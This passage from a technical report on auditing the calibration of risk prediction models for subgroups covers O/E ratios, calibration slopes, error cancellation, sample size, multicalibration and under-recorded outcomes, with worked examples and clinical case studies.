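Removal explains only part of these gaps. In the Dutch data, the ordinary model already had a gap of 2.00. Deleting half of the women with high-level jobs lowered the event rate among women, but the model did not receive sex as an input and could infer it only partly from the other predictors. In the income data, where sex is much easier to infer from the other predictors, the ordinary model had a gap of only 0.32, and removal raised it to 2.12. The artificial deletions also make the gaps larger. With the Dutch data's natural event rates, the average error after removal still differed by 31 percentage points between women and men, compared with 44 after the deletions.

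The slopes changed greatly in some datasets. For women in the income data, the slope fell from 0.96 to 0.06. A woman with a predicted risk of 50% then had only about 19% higher odds of a high income than a woman with a predicted risk of 5%, so the predictions had become nearly useless for telling women apart. For women in the Dutch data, the slope fell from 0.98 to 0.51. (The paper's text gives a range of 1.34 to 1.84 for the slopes in the higher-rate groups, but its table has values from 0.86 to 1.65.)

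In the X-ray data, by contrast, the slopes barely changed. For edema, they went from 0.98 to 0.88 for women and from 0.93 to 0.86 for men, so an auditor who compared only slopes would have found almost no difference between the sexes. The model's overall ability to rank patients also hardly changed. Yet 20.5% of the women's test images and 30.9% of the men's had a positive label for edema, while the average predicted risk was between 27% and 28% for both. O/E was therefore about 0.75 for women and 1.12 for men, compared with 1.00 and 1.04 before removal. These figures use recorded outcomes, with blank labels counted as negative, and under-recording can itself change a slope.

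Parikh and colleagues also tried a weaker form of removal, which matches the groups' representations only among people with the same outcome. For edema, this gave intercepts of −0.42 for women and 0.17 for men. The gap was smaller than with full removal but still much larger than with the ordinary model.

Other fairness methods can worsen calibration too. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) tested models that detect abusive comments, using expected calibration error, the average size of the gap between predictions and event rates. Reweighting the training data roughly tripled the excess error for some identity groups, compared with ordinary training. Group DRO, another training method, removed the differences between groups, but only by making the predictions worse for everyone. Expected calibration error ignores the direction of each gap, so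 these results don't show for which groups the predictions were too low.

### Error patterns and the three measures

The last table uses the same minority group, for which the model predicts 40 events among people at 5% risk and 60 among those at 30%. In each of the first three rows, 140 events occur, so O/E and the calibration intercept are identical, and only the slope shows which risk level the missed events came from. In each of the last two rows, 100 events occur, which matches the predicted total, so only the slope shows any error. With more than two levels of predicted risk, the exact slope would also depend on how many people were at each level.

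| Error pattern | True events at 5% | True events at 30% | O/E | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform under-prediction | 60 | 80 | 1.40 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Under-prediction only at high risk | 40 | 100 | 1.40 | 0.44 | 1.40 |
| Under-prediction only at low risk | 80 | 60 | 1.40 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Offsetting: too low at high risk, too high at low risk | 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.55 |
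| Offsetting: too low at low risk, too high at high risk | 60 | 40 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.54 |

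## Why a check on the whole population can hide a subgroup failure

A model's overall O/E can be exactly 1 even though the model badly under-predicts risk for one group, because over-prediction elsewhere can make up the difference. Let O_g be the number of true events in group g, and E_g the number the model predicts there. Then

O/E = ΣO_g / ΣE_g = Σ (E_g/E) × (O_g/E_g),

since E_g times O_g/E_g is just O_g. The overall O/E is therefore a weighted average of the groups' O/Es, and each group's weight is its share of the predicted events.

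In the worked population, the model predicts 900 events in the majority group and 100 in the minority group, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Using true events, the O/Es are 0.956 and 1.40, and

0.9 × 0.956 + 0.1 × 1.40 = 0.86 + 0.14 = 1.00.

The model predicts 40 events too few in the minority group and 40 too many in the majority group. For the minority group that is an error of four percentage points per person, but for the majority it is less than half a point. (Recorded events give different ratios.)

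The smaller a group's share of predicted events, the more easily a check on the whole population can miss an error in that group. In the table, the minority group's O/E is assumed to be 1.40.

| Minority share of predicted events | Majority O/E that makes the overall O/E 1 | Overall O/E if the majority O/E is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 10% | 0.956 | 1.04 |
| 5% | 0.979 | 1.02 |
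| 1% | 0.996 | 1.004 |

The last column shows that a check on the whole population can miss a small group's failure even when no error in another group offsets it. Under-prediction also shrinks the group's weight, because the weight depends on predicted events. The minority group has 14% of the true events but a weight of only 10%.

The overall calibration intercept always lies between the lowest and highest group intercepts. If it were below all of them, the corrected predictions would still be too low in every group, and so too low in total. In the worked population the overall intercept is 0, between the −0.05 and 0.38 calculated earlier for the two groups. But the overall calibration slope can fall outside the range of the group slopes, and can be 1.00 even when the slope is 0.65 in both groups.

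### Why the overall check usually passes

The most common risk model is a logistic regression, which calculates the logit of the risk as b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_k x_k from the predictors x₁ to x_k. As with the calibration intercept, software chooses the values that make the training outcomes most likely, and this gives one equation per predictor:

Σ x_j(Y − p) = 0.

The intercept b₀ behaves like the coefficient of a predictor that equals 1 for everyone, so its equation is Σ(Y − p) = 0, where Y − p is each person's residual. The model therefore predicts exactly as many events as the training data contain. In those data, its O/E is 1 and its calibration intercept is 0, even if the predictors are useless.

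Insurers call this the balance property, because it makes total premiums match total claims. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, traces it to Nelder and Wedderburn and points out that it depends only on the fitting method, so it holds however the training data arose. It also requires the canonical link, which is the logit for yes-or-no outcomes. Models with other links generally lack the property.

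Adding a group indicator G, which is 1 for the minority group and 0 for everyone else, introduces the equation ΣG(Y − p) = 0. Majority members contribute nothing to this sum, so the residuals must add up to zero within the minority group, and by subtraction within the majority group too. *Covariate adjustment and prediction of mean response in randomised trials* (2017) notes that this doesn't require the rest of the model to be correct. In the worked population, a logistic regression with only an intercept predicts 10% for everyone. With G added, it predicts the true rates of 9.6% for the majority group and 14% for the minority group.

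Without G, the residuals need not balance within the group. The same is true of many machine learning methods, even when the overall total is forced to match. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) gives an example with insurance claims by injured workers, which cost about 13,000 on average. A model built from decision trees predicted too low a total, so the analysts multiplied all its predictions by 1.19. The training total then matched exactly, but the model under-predicted women's claims and over-predicted men's. Spread over all claims in the data, each error came to 284 per claim. A Poisson regression, which has the balance property, had no such error for either sex.

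Methods that shrink coefficients to limit overfitting weaken the guarantee for groups. Ridge regression, for example, subtracts a penalty of λΣb_j² from the log-likelihood, usually leaving out the intercept. The overall total still balances, but the group equation becomes

ΣG(Y − p) = 2λb_G.

If the minority group's risk is higher than the other predictors explain, b_G is positive and the model still predicts too few events for that group.

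All these equalities are exact only in the training data. They hold approximately in new data from the same population if the training set is large relative to the number of coefficients. In the insurance example, the Poisson model's average error on new claims was 125, or about 1% of the average cost. Van Calster and colleagues therefore regard comparing the overall averages as irrelevant in internal validation, where the test patients come from the same source as the training patients.

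The comparison is useful at another hospital or in a later year, because risks may differ for reasons the predictors don't capture. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of blocked heart arteries built on patients from 18 European and American centres. In Innsbruck, the model had a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63.

Balance between predicted and observed events carries over to new data less precisely for a subgroup than for the whole population, because the subgroup has fewer events. With 140 training events in the minority group, chance alone produces an error of about 8% in its predicted total, compared with about 3% for the whole population's 1,000 events.

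### When leaving out the group causes harm

A model can omit group membership and still be right for every group if the other predictors account for the differences in risk. Suppose minority patients have more strokes only because they are older. A model that includes age then needs no group indicator. But a 60-year-old minority patient may have a higher risk than a majority patient with the same predictor values. The model still gives both the same prediction, which is at best an average of the two risks and lies closer to that of the larger group.

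Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, tested this with simulations. Models that left out group membership had calibration errors in subgroups whenever membership helped predict the outcome beyond the other predictors. The exception was when those predictors almost completely identified each person's group, because a model can then learn each group's risk without being given group membership. In US census data, people with the same predicted chance of having public health insurance had different actual rates in nearly all racial and ethnic groups, although the errors appeared small.

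Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, are more optimistic about ordinary training. In their experiment on the incomes of 48,842 people, a logistic regression without the group variable was only slightly less well calibrated than one that included it. They also prove a limit on how wrong a model can be for a group. For squared error, the average gap between predicted risks and event rates in a group is at most

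2√(excess error / group's share of the population).

The excess error is the model's mean squared error minus that of the best possible model that uses both each person's group and the other predictors. Ordinary training makes the excess error small if the model is flexible enough, the training set is large enough and the other predictors predict the group well enough.

However, the limit is loose for small groups. In the worked population, predicting 10% for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.0900, while predicting 9.6% for the majority group and 14% for the minority group gives 0.0898. Even with a difference this small, the limit allows a gap of up to 8.4 percentage points in the minority group, compared with 2.8 in the majority group. The actual minority gap is 4 points, so a model can be within 0.2% of the best possible score and still predict over a quarter too few events in the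 minority group.

Such errors can make using a model worse for a group than not using it. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) describes a model for hospital patients that did not account for whether they had hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The model was much less well calibrated for patients with hypoxia, and at some treatment thresholds, using it had a lower net benefit for them than not using it.

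### Colorectal cancer recurrence with and without race

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a clinical model omits race and ethnicity. The study followed 4,230 patients in Southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

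They built four models of the three-year risk from the same clinical predictors:

- The race-neutral model left out race and ethnicity.
- The race-sensitive model included them and let their effect vary with the stage of the cancer.
- The interaction model let every predictor's effect vary by race and ethnicity.
- The stratified approach fitted a separate model to each group.

They tested the models with five-fold cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the patients and predicting risks for the rest, then repeating this until every patient had a prediction from a model trained on other people. All four models were Cox regressions, which model the time until an event, so the logistic balance equations don't apply exactly. But the training and test patients came from the same population, so the average prediction should still be close to the overall recurrence rate.

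The race-neutral model was well calibrated overall, with an intercept of 0 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.02) and a slope of 1.00, but its slopes for particular groups were less reassuring.

| Model | Patients | Slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Race-neutral | All | 1.00 (0.85 to 1.14) |
| Race-neutral | Black | 1.51 (1.08 to 1.93) |
| Race-sensitive | Black | 1.09 (0.76 to 1.45) |
| Interaction | All | 0.83 (0.71 to 0.97) |
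| Interaction | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.58 (0.31 to 0.95) |

Khor and colleagues interpret the slope of 1.51 as over-prediction for low-risk Black patients and under-prediction for high-risk ones. Including race brought the slope close to 1, although the intervals for the two slopes overlap and the size of the improvement is uncertain. Letting every predictor's effect vary by group made calibration worse. For Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, the interaction model estimated those effects from 490 people, only about 60 of whom had a recurrence, and its predictions were much too spread out. The stratified models had similar problems.

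The paper's intercepts and slopes probably come from a straight line fitted to the risks themselves rather than from a model on the logit scale. With fewer than 500 recurrences, the interval for a logit-scale intercept would be about five times as wide as the one reported. Uniform under-prediction also raises a straight-line slope. If every true risk is 1.4 times the predicted risk, the slope is 1.4, so some of the 1.51 may reflect predictions that were too low for Black patients in general.

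Better calibration did not bring a higher net benefit for every group. Khor and colleagues calculated net benefit at a threshold of 5%, which about three-quarters of patients exceeded. They chose a low threshold because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. The table gives net benefit as a percentage of the maximum possible for each group.

| Strategy | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
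|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-neutral model | 62.7 | 72.5 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| Race-sensitive model | 60.4 | 70.9 | 66.2 | 67.5 |
| Treat everyone as high-risk | 50.5 | 70.5 | 67.5 | 62.3 |

Adding race lowered the net benefit for both White and Black patients, and the paper's error rates show why. Among Black patients, the share of recurrences that the model missed fell from 8.3% to 7.0%, which means it caught about one more recurrence. But the share of recurrence-free patients it flagged rose from 65.0% to 74.9%, and at this threshold the harm from those extra false positives outweighed the benefit of catching one more recurrence. Among White patients, the model flagged fewer people without a recurrence, but the share of recurrences it missed rose from 3.1% to 7.9%.

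Net benefit at a 5% threshold depends only on who falls on each side of it, whereas the calibration slope describes the whole range of predictions. Adding race also made the model slightly worse at ranking Black patients, lowering the c-statistic from 0.79 to 0.76. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for net benefit, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

For Hispanic patients, treating everyone as high-risk beat all four models. Hoessly (2026) proves in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* that a model beats treating everyone exactly when the event rate among people below the threshold is itself below the threshold. In Khor and colleagues' data, 3.1% of all patients with a race-neutral prediction under 5% had a recurrence, so overall the model beats treating everyone at that threshold. Among Hispanic patients with predictions under 5%,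 the rate was 6.4%, which is above the threshold, though the interval, 3.3% to 9.5%, doesn't rule out chance.

### Cancellation inside a named group

A group's own O/E is also a weighted average, so it can hide errors within the group in the same way. Suppose half of each group in the worked population are women, and developers add indicators for minority membership and sex to the model. The table shows what a logistic regression with only these two predictors would give for one possible set of true events.

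| Group | People | Predicted events | True events | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority women | 4,500 | 430 | 410 | 0.95 |
| Majority men | 4,500 | 430 | 450 | 1.05 |
| Minority women | 500 | 70 | 90 | 1.29 |
| Minority men | 500 | 70 | 50 | 0.71 |

O/E is exactly 1 for the minority group, the majority group, all women and all men, yet the model predicts only 70 events among minority women, who had 90. The model's indicators for group and sex make the residuals sum to zero within each group and each sex, but not within each combination of the two. For the residuals to sum to zero within each combination, the model also needs an interaction term that is 1 only for minority women.

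Even a perfect calibration plot for the whole population can hide errors in subgroups. Hoessly constructs a population of 50 men and 50 women in which the model predicts a risk of either 20% or 80% for each person.

| Predicted risk | Men | True rate, men | Women | True rate, women | True rate, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 10% | 10 | 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 10 | 40% | 40 | 90% | 80% |

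The event rate matches the prediction at both levels, so the model has moderate calibration overall. But O/E is 0.50 for men and 1.24 for women, and the calibration intercepts are −1.25 and 1.25. The calibration slope is 0.65 for both sexes, although the overall slope is 1.00.

If doctors treat people with a predicted risk of at least 50%, they treat ten men whose true event rate is 40% and don't treat ten women whose rate is 60%. Treating no men and all women would be better for each group than using the model. Across the whole population, however, the model does better than either treating everyone or treating no one.

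Van Calster and colleagues suggest calibration plots for subgroups whether or not the model uses the grouping variable as a predictor. Plots by race alone or by sex alone would still miss the minority women in the earlier table. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) criticises calibration within a few large groups as too coarse for this reason.

Opposite errors can also cancel out across groups defined by health. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search for groups of similar patients to examine synthetic records based on a commercial score that selects patients for extra care. After the score was converted into a prediction of chronic illness, it had no detectable overall error, but it under-predicted illness in the sickest third of the records and over-predicted it in the rest.

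Black patients were over-represented in that sickest third, which would give them a higher O/E than White patients even if the model made the same error for everyone there. The model's average error also differed between Black and White patients within that third. Applying the same correction to all of the sickest patients' predictions would remove the first source of the disparity but not the second.

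## Small subgroups and subgroups nobody named in advance

In the worked population, the minority group's O/E of 1.40 comes from 140 events against 100 predicted. A group a tenth of the size, with 14 events against 10 predicted, would have the same ratio, but chance could easily produce four extra events. Dividing a population into smaller groups exposes errors that would otherwise cancel out, but having fewer events in each group makes those errors harder to detect.

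### How many events a check needs

The predicted total E is fixed once the model has made its predictions, so the uncertainty in O/E comes from O. If events are independent and fairly rare, O varies roughly like a Poisson count, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The logarithm of O/E then has a standard error of about 1/√O, and an approximate 95% interval runs from

(O/E) ÷ exp(1.96/√O) to (O/E) × exp(1.96/√O).

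With 25 events and an O/E of 1, the interval is 0.68 to 1.48. With 100 events it is 0.82 to 1.22. The minority group's 140 events give 1.19 to 1.65, which excludes 1, while 14 events would give 0.83 to 2.36. The number of people hardly matters once the number of events is known: 25 events among 10,000 people give about the same precision as 25 among 250. (For common events the formula is too cautious. At an event rate of 50%, the real standard error is about 30% smaller.)

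The interval has an 80% chance of excluding 1 when the logarithm of the true ratio is about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the interval plus 0.84 for the power). Detecting a true O/E of *r* therefore requires about (2.8/log r)² events.

| True O/E | Events needed | People needed if the predicted risk is 10% | People needed if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 860 | 7,900 | 79,000 |
| 1.25 | 160 | 1,300 | 13,000 |
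| 1.40 | 70 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 2.00 | 16 | 80 | 800 |

A check with only 25 events would miss a true O/E of 1.25 about four times in five. An interval that includes 1 is therefore weak evidence that a model is right for a small group, and the interval's upper end is more informative than whether it includes 1.

The calibration intercept is about as precise as O/E. Its standard error is roughly 1/√W, where W = Σp(1 − p). When events are rare, W is close to the expected number of events. For the minority group with predictions of 5% and 30%, the intercept is 0.44, with an interval of about 0.25 to 0.63.

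The slope usually needs more data because it compares event rates at high and low predicted risks. Its standard error is about 1/(s√W), where *s* is the standard deviation of the predicted logits, with each person weighted by p(1 − p), and *W* is the sum of those weights. If everyone's prediction is similar, *s* is small and the slope estimate will be imprecise even with many events.

For example, suppose the model predicts 5% for 800 people and 30% for 200. If the true slope is 1, about 95% of estimates fall between 0.79 and 1.21. If the predictions are 8% and 18% instead, the predicted total is still 100 events, but the range widens to 0.52–1.48. Detecting a slope of 0.8 with 80% power takes about 220 events with the widely spread predictions and about 1,160 with the narrower ones. Detecting an O/E of 0.8 with the same power takes about 160 events in either case.

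### Why absolute errors look larger in small groups

Expected calibration error, which ignores the direction of errors, tends to make a model look worse in small groups, even when the model is perfectly calibrated. So does the integrated calibration index, the average distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal.

Suppose everyone in a group of 100 has a true risk of 10%, and the model predicts exactly that. The observed event rate has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 0.03. Across repeated samples, the signed differences between the observed and predicted rates average zero, but the absolute differences average 0.03 × √(2/π), or about 0.024. In a group of 2,500, the average absolute difference is about 0.005. An analyst comparing the two groups would therefore find, on average, five times as much absolute error in the smaller one because of sampling noise alone.

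Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding, because taking the absolute value folds the negative side of the distribution onto the positive side. If the true error at some predicted risk is *e* and its estimate has standard error σ, the average absolute error is

σ√(2/π) exp(−e²/2σ²) + e[2Φ(e/σ) − 1],

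where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When *e* is zero this reduces to σ√(2/π), the noise floor. The bias fades as the true error grows relative to σ. In their illustration, a true error of 0.010 appears as 0.025 on average, but one of 0.045 appears as 0.047.

They propose two kinds of correction. The plug-in method treats the observed error as the true one, calculates how much folding would add to it, and subtracts that amount. The inversion method finds the true error that would produce the observed one on average, and returns zero if the observed error is below the noise floor. In the group of 100, the plug-in method reduces an observed error of 3 percentage points to 2.5, and inversion reduces it to 2.2. For an observed error of 2 points, the corrected values are 1.1 and 0. Either correction can be applied to each point separately or to the whole curve. Inverting the whole curve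 at once shrinks every error by the same factor.

Global inversion did best when the model was perfect or nearly perfect. Across simulations of perfect models, it cut the average index from 2.45 percentage points to 0.83. For miscalibrated models, it removed 72% of the bias in the main results, but the typical error of a single estimate fell only from 1.27 to 1.24 points. The correction makes comparisons between groups fairer but doesn't make a small group's estimate much more precise.

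Sadatsafavi and colleagues also used data from a heart attack trial to show how much the number of test patients matters. They trained one model on 8,830 patients and another on 500, then tested both on samples of different sizes. The table gives the index in percentage points, averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Test patients | Trained on 8,830: uncorrected | Trained on 8,830: global inversion | Trained on 500: uncorrected | Trained on 500: global inversion |
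|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.30 | 0.67 | 1.94 | 1.44 |
| 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.70 | 1.55 |
| 8,000 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| 32,000 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.59 | 1.58 |

With 500 test patients, the better model's 1.30 was barely above the 1.20 a perfect model would produce. An auditor comparing a group of 500 with one of 32,000 could report a threefold disparity caused entirely by group size.

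O/E keeps the sign of the error, so it avoids this bias. If the model is right, the average O/E over repeated samples is 1 in a group of any size. The bias returns if an analyst reports only how far O/E is from 1, without the direction, or picks out the most extreme of many groups. Among 20 groups with 25 predicted events each, the highest O/E averages about 1.4 even when the model is perfect.

### The cost of testing many groups

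Testing 20 separate groups at the usual 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Detecting an O/E of 1.25 takes about 160 events for a single test, but with the correction it takes about 300 events per group for 20 groups and 480 per group for 1,000 groups.

The shortage of events in each group is usually the bigger problem. Five yes-or-no characteristics define 32 combinations, so a dataset with 1,000 events averages only about 31 per combination. After a Bonferroni correction, a check on a group with 31 events would reliably detect only an O/E of about 2 or more.

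Several methods cover more than a short list of named groups without testing every combination separately, but errors in the recorded outcome affect all of them.

### Reordering people by their predicted error

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, replace the many tests with a single one. To look for under-prediction, they test whether any group has a true risk more than δ above its predicted risk, where δ is a tolerance such as five percentage points. The procedure has four steps:

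1. Train several models on part of the data to predict each person's residual, Y − p, from their characteristics.
2. Sort the remaining people from the highest predicted residual to the lowest, keeping only positive ones.
3. Go down the list, adding up (Y − p − δ) multiplied by the predicted residual, and note the highest total reached with any of the residual models.
4. Simulate outcomes in which everyone's true risk is p + δ, repeat step 3 many times, and reject the model if the real maximum exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

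If the model under-predicts for some group and a residual model identifies its members, they appear near the top of the list. The total rises over that part of the list, then levels off or falls. An early peak suggests that the group is small.

Each simulated maximum is taken over the same residual models and stopping points as the observed maximum, so the comparison accounts for the search. This limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% at any sample size. A cross-validated version uses everyone's data for both training and testing, which makes it more likely to find an error, but its 5% limit is exact only in very large samples.

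In the 2024 experiments, the test detected miscalibration more often than the existing methods it was compared with. It found over-prediction that appeared to be confined to a small group in a model of hospital readmission in San Francisco. It also found widespread under-prediction in a classifier of toxic comments. After the classifier's own score, the most useful variable for locating those errors was whether a comment related to Black identities.

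Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in a preprint with the same title, tested a model of death within one year. They trained it on 250,000 patients and audited it on samples of 4,000 to 8,000, with a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points. The detection rate for under-prediction reached 100%, more than five times that of the other methods. Follow-up plots showed the problem was among patients under 60 with predicted risks above 40%. An age check alone would have mixed these patients with many younger patients at low risk.

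The test depends on how well its residual models detect errors in the model being tested. The readmission and mortality models were both random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Feng and colleagues found that random forests are poor at detecting the errors of another random forest. Using several different types of residual model reduces this problem and has little downside. A rejection shows only that some poorly predicted group exists, so identifying the group takes further analysis.

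### Auditing pockets of similar cases

Modenesi and colleagues, whose audit found the offsetting errors in the care-management records, form their groups without using the model's errors. On one part of the data, they train a random forest to predict the outcome and count how often two people end up in the same final branch of a tree. People who often share a final branch are alike in the characteristics that matter for the outcome. They then link each person to about 30 of the most similar people and divide the resulting network into groups, which they call pockets.

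A forest can obscure an error that follows one strong predictor, so the method forms a second set of pockets from predictors weighted by their importance in a ridge regression. It then fixes both sets and uses a separate audit sample to compare predictions with outcomes in each pocket, and between demographic groups within it.

To account for the many comparisons, they use a bootstrap (repeated simulation from the data) to estimate how large the largest error in any pocket would be by chance. That value replaces 1.96 in every interval, and each set of pockets gets half of the allowed false-alarm rate. They test a pocket only if each group compared has at least 100 people, ten expected events and ten expected non-events. With only ten events, the interval is still wide, about 0.54 to 1.86 for an O/E of 1, but the audit also reports which error sizes its intervals rule out.

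In simulations with no planted error, the false alarm rate was mostly near or below 5%, but it rose to 9.1% when outcomes were correlated within each of 150 units, such as hospitals. When the researchers planted an error, the audit located it better than every alternative in 12 of 15 scenarios at the smaller of two error sizes, and in 8 of 15 at the larger. The audit did worst when the error followed a characteristic unrelated to the outcome. In that case, a grouping learned from the model's errors did better. An auditor therefore has reason to use the reordering test as well.

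The audits of real models found errors that overall figures hid or understated. APACHE IVa, a score that predicts death in intensive care, predicted 11.0% mortality against an actual 8.1%, an O/E of 0.74. In a low-risk subgroup that made up half of the stays, it predicted 5.4% against an actual 2.4%, an O/E of 0.44. Two chest X-ray classifiers had no detectable overall error in predicting fluid around the lung, but both under-predicted it by 23 to 28 percentage points in a subgroup that made up 3% of the images.

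Data ran short much sooner for comparisons between demographic groups. In the intensive care records, only two pockets had enough data to compare Black and White patients, and neither showed a detectable difference. The researchers could not compare Hispanic and White patients because the Hispanic patients were concentrated in about four hospitals. In the X-ray data, 53% of women's images were in pockets where men and women could not be compared.

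### Correcting many groups with multicalibration

Multicalibration, which dates from 2017, changes the predictions. The analyst lists the groups, which may overlap, and divides predicted risks into bands such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. The algorithm finds a group and band where the average prediction differs from the event rate by more than a set tolerance, shifts those predictions to close the gap, and repeats until every difference is within the tolerance. It may need many rounds, because correcting the predictions for women also changes the averages for the ethnic groups those women belong to. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* uses a tolerance of one percentage point and skips any combination of group and band with less than 0.1% of the sample, to avoid fitting noise.

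Noam Barda and colleagues applied an adapted version to the records of Clalit, a large Israeli health fund. They tested the Pooled Cohort Equations, which predict cardiovascular disease, on 1.02 million people, and FRAX, which predicts fractures caused by osteoporosis, on 1.12 million. Age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history together defined hundreds of subgroups. The ranges in the table come from their conference abstract, *Addressing Fairness in Prediction Models by Improving Subpopulation Calibration* (2019), and the reductions in variance come from the 2021 journal version.

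| Model | Ratio for everyone, before | Middle 60% of subgroups, before | Middle 60% of subgroups, after | Reduction in variance between subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | 1.01 | 0.81 to 1.49 | 0.97 to 1.07 | 98.8% |
| Fracture | 0.99 | 0.87 to 1.25 | 0.95 to 1.03 | 94.3% |

It is unclear from the abstract whether these ratios are O/E or E/O, so 1.49 could mean severe under-prediction or severe over-prediction. Either way, chance can't explain most of the original spread. Even if every subgroup had only 75 events, chance alone would spread the middle 60% of ratios only from about 0.91 to 1.10. The correction did not harm the models' ability to rank patients, as the c-statistic rose slightly for both.

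These results are good evidence that the method works with very large datasets. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports that Barda and colleagues tested the corrections on a held-out 30% of the data, but not on data from another health system. The minimum subgroup size was 5,000 people, so the worked population's minority group of 1,000 would have been too small to include. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) criticises most applied studies of the method, including Barda and colleagues' study, for using only one dataset each and not testing the method with realistic limits on sample size.

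A fixed tolerance in percentage points can also leave large relative errors where events are rare. With a tolerance of one point, the algorithm accepts a prediction of 2% for people whose event rate is 3%, which is an O/E of 1.5. At a prediction of 40%, the same tolerance allows an O/E of only 1.025. La Cava, Lett and Wan (2022) propose limiting the percentage error instead, which suits O/E better but requires far more data. At a predicted risk of 2%, detecting an O/E of 1.10 takes about 860 events, or 39,000 people in that group.

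## What under-recording does to each measure

A larger sample narrows the interval around O/E, but it doesn't restore events that are missing from the data. To see what those missing events do, suppose that the model stays fixed and that silent negatives are the only errors, so nobody has a recorded event that didn't happen. This suits many medical databases reasonably well: *Can the Use of Bayesian Analysis Methods Correct for Incompleteness* concludes that errors in electronic health records are more often missed cases than false ones. If *m* is the true event rate among people with a particular predicted risk, their recorded event rate is

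P(Y\* = 1 | p) = s × m.

### The ratio, the intercept and the slope

Under-recording changes the number of events in O/E but not the number predicted, so

O\*/E = s × O/E.

If *s* varies between people, *s* here means its average over everyone who had the event. When *s* is 0.7, a correct model has an O\*/E of 0.70 and seems to over-predict, while a model with a true O/E of 1.43 has an O\*/E of 1.00 and seems correct.

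The intercept falls by an amount that depends on how common the event is. If everyone in a group has the same predicted risk, the recorded intercept a\* differs from the true intercept *a* by

a\* − a = logit(sm) − logit(m) = log s + log[(1 − m)/(1 − sm)].

For rare events the last term is close to zero, so the intercept falls by about −log *s*, which is 0.36 when *s* is 0.7. For common events the intercept falls further, because each missing event is also counted as a non-event, which lowers the odds further.

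The effect on the slope comes from comparing how fast logit(sm) and logit(m) change as *m* rises. With *s* constant, the derivative of logit(sm) is 1/[m(1 − sm)] and the derivative of logit(m) is 1/[m(1 − m)]. Under-recording therefore multiplies the true slope by

(1 − m)/(1 − sm),

which is below 1 whenever *s* is. For a correct model, *m* equals *p* and the true slope is 1, so the local slope (the slope at one level of predicted risk) becomes (1 − p)/(1 − sp). The table shows a correct model tested on data that hold 70% of events.

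| Predicted and true risk | Recorded event rate | O\*/E | Calibration intercept | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.70 | −0.36 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 3.5% | 0.70 | −0.37 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 14% | 0.70 | −0.43 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 35% | 0.70 | −0.62 | 0.77 |
| 80% | 56% | 0.70 | −1.15 | 0.45 |

The calibration slope is a logistic regression coefficient, so research on imperfect outcomes in logistic regression applies to it. Valle, Tucker Lima and colleagues (2015), in *Bias in logistic regression due to imperfect diagnostic test results*, cite a proof by Neuhaus that errors unrelated to the predictors pull the coefficients towards zero. Simulations also show this bias. In *Impact of Imperfect Disease Detection on the Identification of Risk Factors*, the underestimate grew as sensitivity fell. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Binary outcome misclassification*, held sensitivity at 0.9 and found more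 bias when the event was more common.

The local slope of a correct model stays above 1 − p, however small *s* is. At a 5% risk it can't fall below 0.95, even if almost every event is missing. So a slope near 1 is not evidence that the records of a rare event are complete.

Under-recording of common events can be mistaken for overfitting because both can push the slope below 1. In *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models* (2023), a model of disease activity had a slope of 1.01 in the development data and 0.78 in new patients. A correct model with predictions near 50% would also have a slope of 0.78 if the data included only 72% of events. But its O\*/E would be 0.72, whereas overfitting alone usually leaves O\*/E close to 1. A low slope together with a low O\*/E is therefore a good reason to check the records for missing events.

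Some papers fit a straight line to the risks instead of their logits, as Khor and colleagues appear to have done for colorectal cancer. Under-recording multiplies that slope by *s*, even for rare events, because the recorded rate rises by only *s* percentage points for each point of true risk. With *s* at 0.7, a correct model of a rare event has a logit slope of almost 1 and a straight-line slope of 0.7. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* cites a more general version of the straight-line result, from 1998.

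### Equal recording in every group

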